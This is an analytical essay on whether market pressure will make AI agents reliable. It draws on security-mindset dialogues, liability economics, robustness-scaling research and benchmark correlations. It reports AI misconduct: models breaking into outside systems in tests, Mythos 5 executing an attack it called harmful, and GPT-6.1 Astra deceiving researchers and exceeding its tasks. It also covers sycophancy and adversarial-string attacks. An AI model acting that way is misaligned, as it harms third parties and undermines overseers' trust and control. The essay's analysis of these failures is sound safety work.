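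Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies that are careless about safety fall behind. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the self-driving industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as testers, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

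They give a similar answer to fears that AI will have the wrong aims. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get to make important decisions.

The self-driving example is good evidence that poor safety can ruin a company, but much of the pressure came from regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. They also don't think market pressure is always enough. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the cost, until regulation made the companies bear it. Social media companies still face little such pressure, since it is hard to prove that a recommendation system caused a particular harm.

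One of the essay's examples also shows that the caution Narayanan and Kapoor describe does not always stop buyers from adopting a tool too early. Epic, a hospital software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat it.

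Slow adoption also protects people only from systems that won't be used until customers trust them. The essay, which excludes military AI, treats deployment as the main source of risk. But in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during tests, and customers could not have prevented that by being more cautious.

### Yudkowsky's security dialogues

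In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote two fictional dialogues about why ordinary development rarely produces secure software. The first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In it, a philanthropist named Amber asks why security needs special attention when programmers already try to stop their programs from misbehaving.

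Coral, a security expert, describes a hypothetical program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. A random input has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of these, so ordinary use would never reveal the problem, but an attacker who understands the program might work out a bad input. Coral adds that the attacker's intelligence matters less than the fact that something is selecting for unusual behaviour instead of coming across it by accident.

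Coral then distinguishes two ways of defending a system. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines attacks and blocks them. If an attacker might read the file of users' passwords, this programmer hides the file, or encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. A programmer with a "security mindset" worries about assuming that nobody can read the file. The better solution is to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still can't log in with what it contains, so the defence no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

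Amber wonders whether several hidden keys would work just as well. Coral replies that anyone who finds a way to read the whole disk can read all of the keys, so their failure would be another case of common-cause failure.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. A developer could rely on an operator to notice a dangerous new ability and switch the system off, but this assumes the operator is faster than the system. It is safer to build a system that can't use any new ability until an operator approves it. The developer then doesn't need to guess how quickly the system might improve.

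The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about when to work on security. Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries, and its founder plans to think about security once a prototype works. Coral says this is hopeless because nobody can add security to a finished system. Every part an attacker can reach is a potential weakness, and so is everything those parts interact with. A secure system also must do less. Coral says that OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because OpenBSD's developers can review only so much code.

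Coral estimates that a careful project in new territory will take at least 50% or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less, and calls this estimate very optimistic. Better tools don't remove the gap, because they speed up careless work too. The careless company will therefore usually reach the market first.

Coral admits that releasing a product and fixing its bugs later is often sensible if its failures can't destroy anything important. Ordinary testing catches the bugs that would trouble many users, but it misses the faults that appear only when something selects for them.

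### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that computer security is a poor guide to machine learning. He argued that few human activities resemble security, and that nobody would recommend a security mindset for raising children with good values. His main argument is that training has no enemy who adapts. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will switch to the 1% that work. But nothing in training will learn to defeat a method that gives models good values 99% of the time, so Pope considers such a method very close to a solution.

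Pope accepts that users attack models once they are released, but argues that models don't need to resist every attack. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person behave badly, yet we don't conclude that nobody has good values. It matters that decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI could likewise try to avoid manipulation. Pope grants that a badly misaligned AI would also be an adversary, but argues that developers should aim not to create one.

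Pope is right that giving a model good values is different from defending a server. Still, training can select for loopholes even without an attacker, as Coral had in mind. The robot vacuum that dumps its own dirt has found a flaw in its reward. A 99% success rate is also less comforting when developers keep making new models. If each new model has an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 models will. And attackers matter for reliability even when a model's values are good. The Go program KataGo had no bad values, but each attempt to repair it still failed against newly trained attackers.

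### Who pays for a rare failure

Economics gives a more general reason to doubt that competition will be enough. Suppose an agent performs 100 million tasks a year, and each severe failure does $1 million of harm. If one task in 100,000 fails severely, the harm comes to $1 billion a year. Suppose also that each tenfold cut in the failure rate costs the developer $20 million a year, and that the developer pays for only a tenth of the harm.

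| Improvement in failure rate | Harm avoided per year | Developer's share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | $900 million | $90 million |
| From 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | $90 million | $9 million |
| From 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | $9 million | $0.9 million |

The first two improvements benefit society by more than they cost, but only the first does so for the developer. If every nine costs the same, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm stops about one nine too early, and a developer that bears a hundredth stops about two too early. If each nine costs more than the last, as many engineers expect, the shortfall is smaller, but fewer nines are worth paying for at all. The third improvement in this example isn't worth $20 million even to society, so it's reasonable to accept some unreliability.

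Customers can't easily reward the more reliable product, because they seldom see rare failures. Suppose a buyer tries two agents on 3,000 tasks each. One fails severely once in 10,000 tasks and the other once in a million. The buyer has a 74% chance of seeing no severe failure from the first and a 99.7% chance of seeing none from the second. Most buyers would conclude that the agents are equally good and choose the cheaper one. Independent testers could pool results from many customers, which would help with failures common enough to appear in the pooled results.

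People outside the transaction have even less influence. For example, the maintainer of the software project that Mythos 5 attacked was not the customer, so they could not punish Anthropic by taking their business elsewhere.

Companies also can't lose more than they are worth. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most 5% of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this exception, writing that it would be little consolation if a careless company eventually went out of business after taking civilization down with it.

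### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, as when a tribunal made Air Canada compensate the customer its chatbot had misled. But software contracts often limit what a customer can recover. Delta Air Lines said the CrowdStrike outage had cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of Delta's figure. In the example above, a developer that paid for 2% of the harm would not buy even the first improvement. Delta sued, and in 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of the case to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, to which the cap might not apply.

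The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people don't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm, and courts can presume a defect when proving one would be excessively difficult. Companies can't use contracts to escape this liability. But the directive compensates individuals for things like injury, property damage and lost data, so it wouldn't cover an airline's lost revenue.

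Insurance could reward reliability before anything goes wrong, because an insurer can charge careful companies less. To do so, the insurer has to estimate how often a system fails, which is difficult when the developer replaces the model every few months. Shared faults are also a problem, because an insurer can afford to cover one client's losses, but 10,000 clients using the same model may all make claims on the same day.

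Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The start-up Armilla has offered cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when AI products perform worse than expected. Such cover gives insurers a financial reason to measure reliability. An exclusion leaves the client to bear any losses, which encourages caution only if the client could pay for them.

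Neither liability nor insurance works for a catastrophe so large that no court could make the company pay.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

If capability alone removed failures, these weak incentives would matter much less. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because a model that is right 100% of the time is automatically consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always expressing certainty. Similarly, a classifier that never makes a mistake can't make more mistakes about one group of people than another.

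They reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can differ in whether their failures are predictable.

The reply is convincing about current agents, but the point about harder benchmarks doesn't settle whether high reliability will come without deliberate work. An airline that wants an agent to change bookings doesn't care how it does on next year's research questions. For a fixed job, growing capability could bring errors close to zero. The bigger difficulty is that even a perfect score on a benchmark of a few thousand tasks can't confirm that errors are that rare.

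Calibration has improved much more than consistency. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same Princeton study, interprets this difference as evidence that intentional optimization works. That would support the fifth premise, but Rabanser and colleagues say they can't confirm this interpretation because companies keep their training methods secret.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

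*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of size more directly. It used two families of models, and the largest model in each had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam. An algorithm then added to each text a short string chosen to make the model change a correct answer.

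Without safety training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. Size did not help on a task that required comparing the lengths of two words.

The researchers also trained models on successful attacks. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, although each round took more computing. They also resisted attacks better when the researchers moved the attacking string from the end of the text to just before the end, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

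In these experiments, when defenders doubled the computing they used for training, attackers could keep up without doubling theirs. The attackers' advantage gradually shrank as models got larger, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. This is uncertain because their models were small by current standards. The results support a version of the fifth premise in which capability makes deliberate safety work more effective but doesn't replace it.

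Studies of larger commercial models have found similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), based on a large public competition to attack AI agents, found little consistent relationship between capability and resistance to attack. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and found that newer or more capable models were not consistently more robust.

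### What safety benchmarks measure

Security is only one part of reliability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety properties improve along with general capability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed.

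| Safety property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing what is morally right | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Calibration | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked capability. The researchers warn that companies can report such scores to present ordinary progress as safety progress, which they call "safetywashing". But a high correlation with capability is also evidence for reliability by default, since it suggests that the measured property will improve as models do. Ren and colleagues draw the same conclusion and advise safety researchers to concentrate on other problems.

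More capable models were better at identifying the right thing to do but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between judgment and action when it described an attack as harmful and then carried it out.

Ren and colleagues also found that the Brier score, which combines calibration with accuracy, had a 96% correlation with accuracy. A more accurate model can get a better score even if it is no better calibrated. On the Princeton scale, a model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident scores 0.76, while one that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident scores 0.91. Because the Princeton researchers include the Brier score in their overall measure of reliability, some of the small improvement they found may only reflect greater accuracy.

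Correlations across models don't show what caused them, because companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Newer results are mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores on knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the sample was expanded to about 40 models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, while the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Either change could be due to chance.

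Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo scored 30% and 28% on a difficult science test, but 0.89 and 0.35 on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, where 1 is safest. The second test counts a failed attempt as safe, so its scores depend on a model's ability as well as on whether it attempts the task. Wang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but one would expect such differences if developers' choices matter a great deal.

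### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Observers had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests, it reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

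The model was meant to be more capable but fell short of OpenAI's standards, which is evidence against the idea that greater capability brings reliability. The company found the deception because it had tests designed to look for it. A customer trying the model on ordinary tasks might never have noticed.

The decision also counts against the most pessimistic view of companies, because OpenAI gave up a release in a competitive market though no law required it to. Its motives may have been partly commercial, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The incidents of that summer had also put OpenAI under political pressure, and it signed the White House accord the next day. One decision can't show what the company would do if a delay cost more or the fault were harder to see.

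### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing is a large test of whether AI can make software more reliable by repairing it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, so they could secure their software. The project makes software more reliable only if somebody fixes the flaws the model finds.

After a flaw is found, a maintainer has to confirm that it is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. If AI finds 100 flaws a week in a project whose maintainers can fix 20, the backlog grows by 80 a week. Attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws before the maintainers fix them.

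Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in one month, which shows that a rich company with paying customers can repair flaws quickly. But volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies depend on, and none of those companies has to pay for the repairs. AI can make each repair cheaper, but someone still has to take responsibility for it.

### Faults that markets punish

Competition is most effective at reducing faults that are frequent, easy to trace to a product and harmful to the buyer, so it is least effective against rare faults that hurt someone else.

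| Fault | Who notices | Who bears most of the harm | Pressure from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent often fails to finish its work | The customer, within days | The customer | Strong |
| An agent is confident when it is wrong | The customer, after some expensive mistakes | The customer | Moderate |
| An unusual attack makes an agent leak data | Perhaps only the attacker | The customer's own clients | Weak until a leak becomes public |
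| An agent breaks into a stranger's computer | The stranger, if anyone | The stranger | Weak |
| A model causes an irreversible catastrophe | Everyone, too late | Everyone | None afterwards |

The fifth premise is probably false for the first fault and largely false for the second. Developers will keep reducing these errors because their sales depend on it, so AI is unlikely to stay as unreliable as it is now. The premise is well supported for the last three faults. Greater capability doesn't consistently remove them, and developers have too little to gain from removing them unless someone changes the incentives.

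Fixing an AI agent's visible faults may make its hidden ones more dangerous, because customers will give more important work to an agent that no longer makes obvious mistakes.

Governments and companies can create market pressure to fix some faults. If developers had to report every serious incident, customers could learn about attacks on strangers and choose a safer supplier. If strangers could recover the full cost of damage, developers would have a financial reason to prevent it. But these remedies require incidents to report and survivors to compensate, so preventing an irreversible failure will take work that no customer has asked for.
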